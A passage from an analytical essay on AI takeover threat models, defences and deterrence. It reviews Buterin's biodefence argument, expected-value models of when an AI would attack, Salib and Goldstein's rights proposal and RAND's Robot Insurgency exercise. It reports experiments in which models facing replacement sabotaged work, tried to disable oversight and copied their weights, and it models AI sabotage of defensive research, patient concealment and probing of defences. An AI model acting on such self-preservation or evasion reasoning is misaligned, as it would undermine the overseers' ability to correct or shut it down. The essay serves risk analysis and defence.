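Buterin's claim about measles therefore barely holds with an 18-fold reduction, and fails with a 10-fold one, which would leave the reproduction number between 1.2 and 1.8. With a reproduction number of 15, a single case leads to about 50,000 new ones in the fourth round of infection, while with 0.83, a hundred cases lead to about 500 more before the outbreak ends.

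The multiplication also assumes that the defences are nearly everywhere. Suppose they cut transmission 18-fold where people have installed them and do nothing elsewhere. A measles-like virus with a reproduction number of 15 would keep spreading if just over 1 per cent of its normal transmission happened in unprotected homes, buses or countries. For a virus with a reproduction number of 3, roughly that of early Covid-19, the limit would be about 29 per cent, so partial coverage could stop it.

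Quick detection is the most likely of the three to fail, because the virus in the story spreads without symptoms. Without quick detection, the total reduction in transmission is only sixfold, which would leave a measles-like virus with a reproduction number of 2.5. Buterin assumes detection within hours, but SecureBio's sequencing still takes about fourteen days.

An attacker could also infect many people directly. If it infected 10 million and the reproduction number were 0.83, about 60 million people in total would catch the disease. That would be terrible but still a partial failure, because less than 1 per cent of humanity would be infected.

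Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous. He claims only that it would probably not end in a clean annihilation, and that the likelihood of partial failure might deter the AI from trying. He also admits that his biological defences don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of normal biological molecules, which immune systems might not recognise), but he thinks neither could produce such a sudden victory.

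### Three preconditions

Buterin says that defences on this scale would work only under three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control all of them.
2. The leading AI can't hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once.
3. The leading AI doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

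He thinks the first could go either way, because governments might all rely on one contractor or might choose locally developed, open-source technology. He is more hopeful about the second. Once developers have AI that finds errors as well as an attacker can, he expects them to remove the errors before releasing the software. Machine-checked proofs partly support this expectation.

For the third condition, he wants less centralised media and an AI assistant on each person's device that is loyal to that person and warns of manipulation. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such an assistant quickly would be hard, so he suggests starting with politicians, officials and programmers.

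All three conditions concern who controls the defences. A city could fit every school with excellent filters and still fail to meet the first two conditions if the leading AI company's software ran the filters.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* and answered it point by point in the comments. He accepts that a friendly rival superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, but objects that the race ending has no such rival because nobody in it learns how to make AI systems loyal to anyone. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, so that the leaders' misaligned systems develop nearly all the new technology. Those systems would sabotage any defence that threatened their plans, and a personal AI assistant would not help if it came from the same source.

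Another commenter, Viliam, gives an example of such sabotage. An AI system could design filters that stop every virus except one, and later release that virus.

Abram Demski adds that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can describe. He is right that refuting one plan doesn't refute them all, but some of Buterin's defences work against a broad range of biological attacks, though not against non-biological weapons. A good filter removes particles whatever virus they carry, so its designers don't have to guess which one an attacker will choose. Demski also doubts that hundreds of AI companies would help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods on similar data.

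Yudkowsky, who said he had not yet read Buterin's essay, posted a general challenge to people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead. He asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis. He also wrote that governments did not invest massively in fast defences even after Covid-19. Spending in 2026 meets this objection only in part, because SecureBio's monitoring is still far from covering a whole country. Buterin could reply that today's slow institutions are a poor guide to a world where AI does most of the work, but people would still have to decide to build the defences.

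Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences would be no safer than one, since they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the gains. Tom Davidson asks why none of them would side with a human group. He argues that one defector could expose the others, and that people can make offers backed by law, whereas AI systems plotting an illegal seizure of power would have less reason to trust one another's promises. He compares them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after they win.

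Finnveden replied that people probably wouldn't offer enough and might be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson then conceded that superintelligences would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, but that people might not.

In *AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare a world with one superintelligence to a world with many, supposing that each has a 50 per cent chance of being aligned. A single superintelligence would give humanity a 50 per cent chance of survival. If there were many, about half would be aligned, and people might keep about half of the world's resources if the aligned and misaligned systems bargained. But the two sides might fight instead, the misaligned systems might still destroy humanity easily, and the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced their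 capabilities.

The case for AI-built defences therefore depends on at least one capable AI system being trustworthy and independent of the others. More filters can't make up for the lack of such a system if misaligned systems control how the filters are made.

### Slow construction and sabotaged research

Kokotajlo thinks aligned systems six months behind the leader would probably lose. Davidson replies that taking over and installing defences both involve years of physical work, so a six-month lag seems tolerable.

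Which of them is right depends largely on how fast industry grows. A defender six months behind has about 70 per cent of the leader's industrial capacity if both sides' capacity doubles every year, but less than 2 per cent if it doubles every month. Similarly, the course of events in Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, depends more on how quickly AI improves after reaching human level than on the year when it reaches that level.

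Davidson also thinks people might catch an AI system sabotaging defensive research. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas and ask human experts separately for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admits a company probably wouldn't make this much effort.

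Kokotajlo expects the evidence to be too ambiguous. An AI system could fund many impressive defensive projects but leave out the ones that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether the omissions were sinister or merely reflected different priorities. When Finnveden objected that a whole company acting together would have more influence than a few worried individuals, Kokotajlo agreed. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI.

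The plot of *AI 2027* supports both Davidson and Kokotajlo. The researchers catch Agent-4, as Davidson hopes, but OpenBrain's leaders then find reasons to continue, which is what Kokotajlo fears. Detection methods are worth more if someone decides in advance what evidence would justify stopping.

Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be much less "clean" than the scenario and might look more like a messy war than a single biological strike. He also accepts that Buterin's three conditions could prevent an instant victory, but he doesn't think they would prevent an eventual one. A country such as France might have a power grid and networks that no superintelligence could hack, and still lose to an army of robots and drones built in the United States and China.

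### While AI still needs people

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the attack comes in mid-2030. People live for about two and a half years alongside a system that can outthink them, though it may still need them for part of that time.

Killing people too early could also stop the AI from running. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. People operate the power stations, maintain the lines and make the parts, and without them most large grids would probably fail within days. Advanced chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers in many countries. Until robots can do all this work, an AI system has to keep human industry going in order to keep running on a large scale.

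This dependence may be weaker than it looks. A system efficient enough to run on a single chip could keep running on a solar panel, use a couple of robots to scavenge more chips and panels, and rebuild slowly over decades. An AI system could also get people to work for it by paying, deceiving or threatening them. So the length of this period depends mainly on how much computing power the AI needs and how much of mining, energy and manufacturing people have already automated.

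During this period, people could test AI systems, compare the systems' research with independent work, and shut down data centres while human crews still control the power. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have the weaker Agent-3 help design a more transparent successor. Food stores and hand pumps would make a shutdown easier to bear, so officials would be more likely to order one.

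Some kinds of resilience could shorten the period in which an AI still needs people. A power grid that robots can repair without human crews would recover faster from a hurricane, but it would also keep running for an AI that no longer needed people. Training more human repair crews avoids that problem, though it costs more.

None of this helps if people suspect nothing. In *AI 2027*, people trust the AI more with every week that passes without open treachery. They have years to act, but they use that time to hand over more control.

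### What a pause can achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the value of extra time by dividing the risk of losing control into two parts. One accumulates for every month that people operate a model of a given capability, and the other comes with each step to a more capable model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged. Delay on its own therefore increases the risk. It reduces the risk only if safety research in the meantime makes the later models less dangerous.

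Gan adds up the danger over time into a total, H, which gives a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). For development at full speed, he uses the AI Futures Project's example of a 75 per cent chance, or an H of about 1.39. Suppose a one-year pause adds 0.12 to H, or 1 per cent a month. If research during that year halves all the later danger, H falls to about 0.81 and the chance of catastrophe to 56 per cent. If the research achieves nothing, H rises to about 1.51 and the chance to 78 per cent.

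In Gan's own calculation, the gain can be much larger. A laboratory could lower the risk from 75 to 8 per cent by first putting all its computing power into safety research, then developing AI on its original schedule while still using the spare capacity for safety. Its customers would lose 13 per cent of the value of its services over five years.

The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan's scenario keeps the risk below a monthly ceiling and finishes no more than a year late, which requires research to make the final model 57 times less dangerous. That means halving the danger almost six times. With every computer working on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research needs about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

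Gan is writing about delays to AI development. Hardening instead delays a successful attack, and companies may keep building more powerful systems in the meantime, so a longer delay could end in a worse disaster.

### The doomed climber

That danger is the subject of *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (2025), in which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Just over a metre up, she asks for chalk. The chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, so giving it to her could turn a few broken bones into a death. Safety measures for AI, they argue, may do the same. Their argument has four premises:

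1. A serious AI failure is certain. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures increase the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

The argument applies to some kinds of resilience more than others. Hardening that stops weak AI systems from doing serious damage might postpone the first failure until a stronger system appears, but a grain store would not obviously do so. Cappelen and colleagues say they do not object to ordinary mitigation, such as developing an antiviral for a virus that an AI system is about to release, unless it encourages faster AI development.

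However, they doubt that mitigation could cope with the final catastrophe, because it relies on fallible people and equipment, and because repairing damage takes much more precision than causing it. Even if protection kept pace with danger on average, it would sometimes fall behind, and a brief lapse would do more harm as AI became more powerful.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much a delay would have to achieve. Suppose a failure today has a 5 per cent chance of being total, and a failure in five years has a 40 per cent chance. If people used the five years to cut the chance that AI fails at all from 100 to 50 per cent, and the chance that a failure is total from 40 to 20 per cent, the risk of total failure would be 10 per cent (0.5 × 20), still twice the risk from a failure today.

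But this comparison assumes that the early failure ends the danger. If companies went back to building stronger systems a year later, people would suffer the first disaster and still face the second. Cappelen and colleagues consider a version of this objection in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city. Even if nobody can save the town or the city, it is still right to save the village. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that losing the village might lead people to protect the town better. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that people would learn the right lesson from a disaster caused by a weaker AI.

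Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their argument also stops applying once AI is powerful enough to cause the maximum damage, if there is a maximum. They suggest there may not be one, since an AI could torture people instead of killing them. But for someone who thinks any superintelligence would cause extinction, delaying the attack once AI is that powerful makes the outcome no worse and gives people more years to live.

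Few replies have been published. In an online forum discussion of Cappelen and colleagues' abstract, one reader asked whether the argument assumed its conclusion. The first premise does assume a good deal, because preventing failure is the whole purpose of safety work. Another reader pointed out that many safety advocates want to pause or halt AI development. The third premise doesn't apply to a halt, because AI would stop advancing.

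Academic critics have focused on a related argument by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that preventing small accidents may remove the warnings that would persuade people to ban dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find this intuitively appealing but doubt that it is right to expose people to serious harm for such an uncertain benefit. They also question whether it would work, since companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one might come too late, and a deceptive AI might give no warning. They would rather use public anger about lost jobs to build support for a ban.

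Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered that they never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally important sense. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident when one happens. Governments could use an accident this way and still limit the damage, since a power cut that hospitals survived could be as strong a reason for new laws as one that killed patients.

### What the authors of AI 2027 now recommend

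By 2026 the team behind *AI 2027* had moved from describing a catastrophe to recommending a delay. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, the American and Chinese governments act decisively and postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries make a verified deal and proceed cautiously for a decade while they solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible.

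Spreading power widely resembles Buterin's first condition, and Kokotajlo had already agreed with him in 2025 that relying on a single dominant AI was dangerous. They differ more about priorities. Buterin would put more effort into making potential victims harder to hurt than into hunting down every threat. Kokotajlo agrees where that is feasible, but points out that societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't give everyone body armour. For superintelligence, he thinks the best strategy is to ensure the most powerful systems are aligned.

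The team doesn't expect its plan to happen. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance, and that they estimate a 48 per cent chance of the deal collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. In August, the team also moved its forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI slightly earlier, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

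That month they also published proposals for slowing down American companies without such a deal. Gan says the options include a temporary pause, a minimum share of computing power for safety research, a nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research, and a limit on the risk each company may take. The team estimates that the closest rival would catch up about twelve months after the leading country stopped. A year might be enough to add detection sites and manual controls in some places, but not to refit most of the world's buildings, which a defence against a measles-like engineered virus would require.

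## Whether a harder takeover is a less likely one

Even a half-finished defence might protect people if an AI system saw it, doubted it could win and so didn't attack. Buterin relies partly on this kind of deterrence in *My response to AI 2027*, where he expects that an AI already in a powerful position would be less willing to attack if the attack would probably fail in part.

Gruetzemacher describes two ways resilience could deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. It makes a takeover harder to plan, because the AI has to rely on steps that may not work. It also makes people's threats against the AI more believable. If cutting off a country's electricity would kill millions, its leaders might never give the order, and an AI that understood this could ignore the threat. Leaders would be more willing to give the order if the country had stores of food and medicine, and backup power.

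### When an attack is worth attempting

Suppose an AI system values victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and let S be the value it expects if it doesn't attack. If its chance of success is P, an attack is worth P × 1 + (1 − P) × 0 = P. An AI that maximises expected value therefore attacks when P is greater than S.

| Value of present position (S) | Chance of success, before and after hardening | Does the AI attack? | Risk of takeover, before and after |
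|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% → 80% | Yes, in both cases | 95% → 80% |
| 0.3 | 35% → 25% | Only before hardening | 35% → 0% |
| 0.02 | 35% → 5% | Yes, in both cases | 35% → 5% |

If S is 0.3, cutting the chance of success from 95 to 80 per cent doesn't stop the AI from attacking, although more of its attempts would fail. The smaller cut from 35 to 25 per cent removes the entire risk, because the attack is no longer worth attempting. A funder can't observe P or S, so it can't know whether the next improvement will deter an attack.

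If S is 0.02, perhaps because the AI expects its developers to replace it, even a 5 per cent chance of success is worth taking. Hardening then does not deter the AI, but it still makes 95 per cent of attempts fail. This protection is more dependable than deterrence because it works whatever the AI wants or believes.

Gruetzemacher's point about believable threats fits the same formula. Suppose a national power cut would stop an attack nine times in ten, and nothing else would stop it. If there is a 20 per cent chance that leaders would order the cut, the AI's chance of success is 82 per cent. If emergency stores raised that chance to 80 per cent, the AI's chance of success would fall to 28 per cent, just below an S of 0.3.

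Buterin's version works best when S is high. An AI that already had nine-tenths of what it wanted would turn down an attack with an 85 per cent chance of success. But people might have lost control by then, as they do in *AI 2027* before the AI attacks. Deterring the AI at that stage could save billions of lives without preventing a total failure.

### An AI that expects replacement

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates how the risk of shutdown affects an AI's decision to seize control. In its model, an AI earns one unit of reward at each step, and people may shut it down permanently at any step. Seizing control carries a one-time penalty but ends that risk. The AI also discounts the future, so a reward one step later is worth slightly less.

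In his main example, people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting the AI down at each step, and the AI values each step's reward at 99 per cent of the one before. If one unit is one step's reward, cooperation is worth about 50 units to the AI and permanent freedom is worth 99. The AI therefore gains by fighting as long as it loses less than 48.75 units in the fight.

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so his model leaves out the chance of failure, which is the main thing hardening is meant to change. If a failed attack gains the AI nothing and fighting has no other downside, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 50.25 ÷ 99, or about 51 per cent. This threshold is very different for other shutdown risks.

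| Chance of shutdown at each step | Chance of success that makes an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never worthwhile |
| 1% | 51% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

In this model, victory brings the AI only safety, so it never attacks when the shutdown risk is zero. If victory also brought it more computers or land, all the thresholds would be lower. The table still shows a conflict between two safety measures. When developers are quick to replace suspect systems, they remove some dangerous ones but also give the remaining systems less reason to hold back.

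Gruetzemacher likewise thinks that systems facing replacement might take significant risks, even after people had closed off the easiest routes to takeover. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some responded by making subtle deliberate mistakes, trying to disable their oversight, or copying what they took to be their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. These results are evidence that the prospect of replacement can prompt resistance, but not that the models weighed their chances of success, which deterrence would require.

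Threatening worse punishment would not help much. Nuclear deterrence works because a failed first strike leaves the attacker far worse off than doing nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which is mainly about races between AI developers, gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Ignoring the resources used in the strike itself, the prize must be worth at least D × (1 − π) ÷ π, where D is the damage from retaliation and π is the chance that the strike prevents it. If D is 10, the prize must be worth at least 10 when π is 50 per cent, and at least 90 when π is 10 per cent.

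An AI that already expects to be shut down has no comparable loss to fear. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue for this reason that fines and criminal penalties would not deter it. To deter it, people would have to give it something to lose.

### Salib and Goldstein's model

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. A human "attack" includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

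| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

These numbers follow from four assumptions: a successful attacker gains resources, attacks destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over, attacking is better than having to defend, and mutual attacks destroy more than an attack by one side. This creates a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

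Resilience alone doesn't solve this problem. Suppose hardening cut the AI's payoff for a one-sided attack from 5,000 to 2,500. The AI would then prefer peace if it expected people to leave it alone. But people would still gain by shutting it down, since they would get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The AI would expect this and fight, because it gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by submitting.

In one version of the model, a legal right not to be deleted raises the AI's payoff for obeying to 1,500, which is enough to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein consider this solution fragile, because people give something up by granting the right and the AI would expect them to withdraw it later. The solution also depends on the exact payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 in total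 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both.

They instead propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade, for example, a new vaccine for computing time to use as it liked. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than the 5,000 a side would get from a one-sided attack. Peace is then stable if both sides expect it, but mutual attack is also stable if both expect that.

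Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only for a very patient AI. If each exchange carried a 0.1 per cent chance of ending the trade for good, the expected total from trade would never rise above 3,000, however long the two sides planned to continue. If hardening reduced the value of a one-sided attack to 2,000, trade worth 3,000 would be the better choice. Trade raises S and hardening lowers P, so each makes the other more effective.

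Their model also lowers the standard that defences have to meet. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make conflict less attractive to an AI. So would a system that crippled the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people. If such a system would destroy half the value of winning, an AI with an S of 0.3 would need a 60 per cent chance of success, twice as high as before. An AI with an S of 0.02 would need only 4 per cent, so the system would hardly deter it.

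All of this applies to what Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful AI, which can threaten humanity but could lose. They say rights make no difference if an AI could defeat people with almost no loss to itself and would gain nothing from trading with them, because "we are dead either way". They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach that point, since even a system better than people at every task might gain by leaving some work to them.

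### Attitudes to risk

So far we have assumed that the AI values a 30 per cent chance of everything as much as a certain 30 per cent. People usually prefer the certain share. An AI might too if extra resources became less useful to it as it acquired more.

Suppose the value the AI places on resources is the square root of the amount it controls. A guaranteed 30 per cent of what it would control after winning is then worth about 55 per cent as much as winning, so it would attack only if its chance of success were higher than that. If its goal needed no more than 30 per cent of the resources, it would gain nothing by attacking. If anything short of complete control were worthless to it, it would attack with almost any chance of success.

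However, risk aversion might not restrain an AI that expects to be replaced. If the AI were guaranteed a 2 per cent share, the square-root rule would raise its threshold to 14 per cent, and it would turn down a 5 per cent chance of victory. But an S of 0.02 might instead mean a 2 per cent chance of escaping replacement and eventually getting everything. The AI would then be choosing between a 5 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of the same outcome, and would take the 5 per cent however cautious it was.

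### Several AI systems

Competition between AI systems can make each of them more willing to attack. If a system with an S of 0.3 thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a rival would take over first and leave it nothing, its S would fall to 0.15. It would then be willing to attack with a 25 per cent chance of success, which would otherwise be too low.

Deterrence would also have to work on every system. If each of ten systems independently had a 5 per cent chance of being desperate or confident enough to attack, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one would attack.

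On the other hand, rivals might help to defend people, or demand a share of the gains. If three systems, each with an S of 0.3, attacked together and split the prize equally, they would each need a 90 per cent chance of success. An alliance might give them that chance, but Finnveden and Davidson have not resolved their dispute over whether such alliances would hold together. Buterin thinks defence is unrealistic where one developer is far ahead of everyone else, which is one reason he wants AI technology to spread widely.

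### The patient attacker

A patient AI is the most serious problem for deterrence. Suppose an AI has a 40 per cent chance of success today, expects a 90 per cent chance in two years, and has an 80 per cent chance of going undetected until then. Waiting gives it a 72 per cent chance of success, so it should wait even though an attack today would be worthwhile. People might mistake its patience for proof that their defences had deterred it.

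In Saklakov's model, an AI's chance of success is always 100 per cent, so it gains nothing by waiting and attacks either at once or never. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if an AI could improve its chances by waiting.

Expected replacement now has the opposite effect. If developers replaced their systems so often that the AI had only a 30 per cent chance of lasting two years, its overall chance of success if it waited would be 27 per cent. It would do better to attack immediately, with a 40 per cent chance. People would then face an earlier attempt that was more likely to fail. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much damage a failed attempt does.

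Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that preventive wars, which states start to stop a rival growing stronger, and pre-emptive attacks, which they launch to strike first, share a mechanism. In both cases, the two sides can't reliably promise not to exploit an advantage later. Salib and Goldstein apply this reasoning to people, who may want to shut AI systems down before the systems become too strong.

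Suppose a hardening programme would lower an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 40 per cent now to 25 per cent next year. An AI that would otherwise have waited for a 90 per cent chance now has a reason to attack before the work is finished. That might still be better for people than facing the stronger attack later, but a slow, public programme could provoke the attempt it was supposed to prevent.

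Defenders of deterrence can reply that waiting is also risky for the AI. People may detect it, a rival may take over first, or researchers may learn to build systems that have no goal of taking over. Salib and Goldstein would add legal limits on AI systems that improve themselves without human oversight, along with continued investment in people's defences. These replies show that deterrence can last for a time. For it to last indefinitely, defences would have to keep pace with every new generation of AI. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that they fell too far behind, deterrence would have about a 65 per cent chance of failing within ten years.

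### Misjudged chances and visible defences

Whether an AI attacks depends on its estimate of its chances, which may be wrong. It may be overconfident and lose to strong defences, or be too cautious to attack weak ones. If there are many systems, those that attack will tend to be the ones that most overestimate their chances.

The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's account of why rational states fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his reasons is that each side has private information about its own strength and an incentive to misrepresent it. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that this problem would be especially severe between people and AI, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems are hard to interpret, and the two sides may analyse the same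 information differently.

Uncertainty alone does not deter an AI that maximises expected value, though Gruetzemacher expects uncertainty to deter an attack. If the AI thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 20 or 60 per cent, it will act as though the chance were 40 per cent, and attack if S is 0.3. Uncertainty deters only an AI that dislikes risk or one that can expect to learn more by waiting. An AI that waits to learn more may use the time to probe the defences.

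People could try to correct the AI's mistakes by showing it their defences, but that would also help it prepare. Suppose a secret defence lowers the AI's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent. Unaware of the defence, the AI attacks and fails three times in four. If people reveal the defence and the AI can then raise its chance to 40 per cent, it still attacks, and it wins more often than if the defence had stayed secret. If it can raise its chance only to 28 per cent, that is too low for it to attack, so revealing the defence prevents the attack.

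Publicity is therefore safest for defences that don't rely on surprise, such as a physical switch at a power station or a large store of food. Governments could also announce that they had rehearsed a shutdown without publishing the full plan. None of this would deter an AI that correctly believed it would win 95 per cent of the time. Buterin responds that people can still make it harder for the leading AI to defeat everyone else. This supports building stronger defences, but they would have to be strong enough to deter the AI.

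### What the AI has to want

Deterrence can work only if an AI chooses its actions partly by their consequences, cares about something it could lose, and can get enough of what it wants without taking over. An AI that wanted a modest amount of computing time could meet these conditions, but one that wanted to control everything, or that valued harming people for its own sake, probably could not.

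How much the AI values the future also affects whether it fights. In Saklakov's model, a very short-sighted AI doesn't fight even when it has a 50 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, because it hardly values the future freedom it would win. A far-sighted AI has more to gain from victory, but also more to lose if people would otherwise let it keep running. An AI that strongly valued human control would never attack, so people would not need to deter it.

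Some AI systems may not have stable goals. If a system attacked because of a quirk of its training, or because it was imitating a character in a story, changing its chance of success might not affect its behaviour. Gruetzemacher also limits deterrence to adversarial incidents, so deterrence does not reduce the risk of accidental or gradual losses of control.

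## Failed attempts and partial failures in exercises and incidents

Deterrence fails when an AI system attacks even though it is likely to lose. Resilience would be most useful in those cases, because people would need to survive the attack and could recover afterward. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether such attacks would happen.

### Attempts that come too early

An AI system that misjudged its chances, had narrow goals or expected to be replaced might attack before it was strong enough to win. It would probably use what already exists, such as attacks on banks and power companies, blackmail, a known pathogen, or people it had paid or deceived, because it could not count on inventing new weapons. Disorder alone might help it, since overwhelmed authorities would be slower to hunt for its copies. Backup generators and food stores are well suited to defending against this kind of attack,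 because they only have to keep a country working while people find and shut down the machines the AI runs on.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect no warning shots from a superintelligence. Both views could be right about different systems. Suppose nine weak systems attack over several years and fail, while a tenth, far more capable, waits and wins. People would have a perfect record until the tenth attacked. Resilience would have saved many lives in the first nine attacks but would not have changed the outcome of the tenth.

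### The Robot Insurgency exercises

RAND rehearsed an intermediate case in a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months from spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025). Each two-hour run had 11 to 14 players, who acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

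Of the 50 places, 7 went to current or former senior officials, 10 to current or former government staff, and 33 to analysts from RAND and other organisations. The mix varied greatly between runs. Nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had worked in government.

In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks were happening abroad, and nobody knew who was responsible. By the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents acting on their own. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. They did not communicate, so no one knew their goals.

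The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks as fast as possible. A government can hardly do both at once, and a wrong guess about the attacker in the first week could use up the time when containment is easiest.

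The players therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested hardening critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This practical argument for hardening doesn't depend on any forecast about rogue AI.

All four groups also tried to shut down infected machines, but struggled because they didn't know which machines were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off, or how to reach all the manufacturers, some of them foreign. With nothing better available, they used the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors. In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics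 over a wide area.

Two groups discussed the public's role without reaching agreement. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

The players' list of missing capabilities overlaps heavily with what resilience funders could buy:

- backup systems for finance, food and health care;
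- communications that a rogue AI had not penetrated;
- shutdown switches built physically into machines, with manual controls as a fallback;
- experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly;
- a private channel to Beijing for discussing a rogue AI.

Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far, which was one reason they stressed preparing beforehand. But nobody tested whether the backups they wanted would have survived agents that had already taken over the original systems. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players better-protected infrastructure. A funder would learn more from comparing those runs with the first four than from the list of what players wanted.

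### What a scripted opponent leaves out

The AI agents in Robot Insurgency followed a script. Whatever the players decided in the first turn, the agents had spread worldwide by the second, and no group could win or lose. RAND's designers also made the agents strong enough to seize factories but not to stop the president's advisers from meeting a week later. The designers assumed there would be an intermediate stage, so the exercise can't be evidence for one.

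No human can play a superintelligence convincingly, because its best move may be one that neither the game's designers nor its players would think of. Smith and colleagues claim only that games help people explore a problem whose structure they don't yet understand.

Even so, exercises like this can reveal weaknesses. Officials who can't list the machines they need to switch off when facing a script won't be able to do so against something cleverer. Success against the script would have been much weaker evidence that they were prepared.

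Another RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found similar gaps without using a game. It found no agreement on the warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Detection relies largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, and models may behave differently when tested. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Whether a failure stays partial could therefore depend on how quickly people notice it.

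A third RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), argues for resilience against a different danger. Countries may race for AGI because they expect the winner to dominate its rivals, and the race could lead to war. Using the Cold War as its model, the paper recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, because enemies have less reason to attack a country that can ride out an attack.

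This argument would hold even if nothing could stop a rogue superintelligence, because a war between states could come first. But Frelinger and Mueller don't want to restrict the pace of AI progress, and Krueger would say that this leaves the main danger unaddressed. Data centres that could keep running through a foreign attack might also be harder for their own government to shut down, which would conflict with containment.

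### Incidents in 2026

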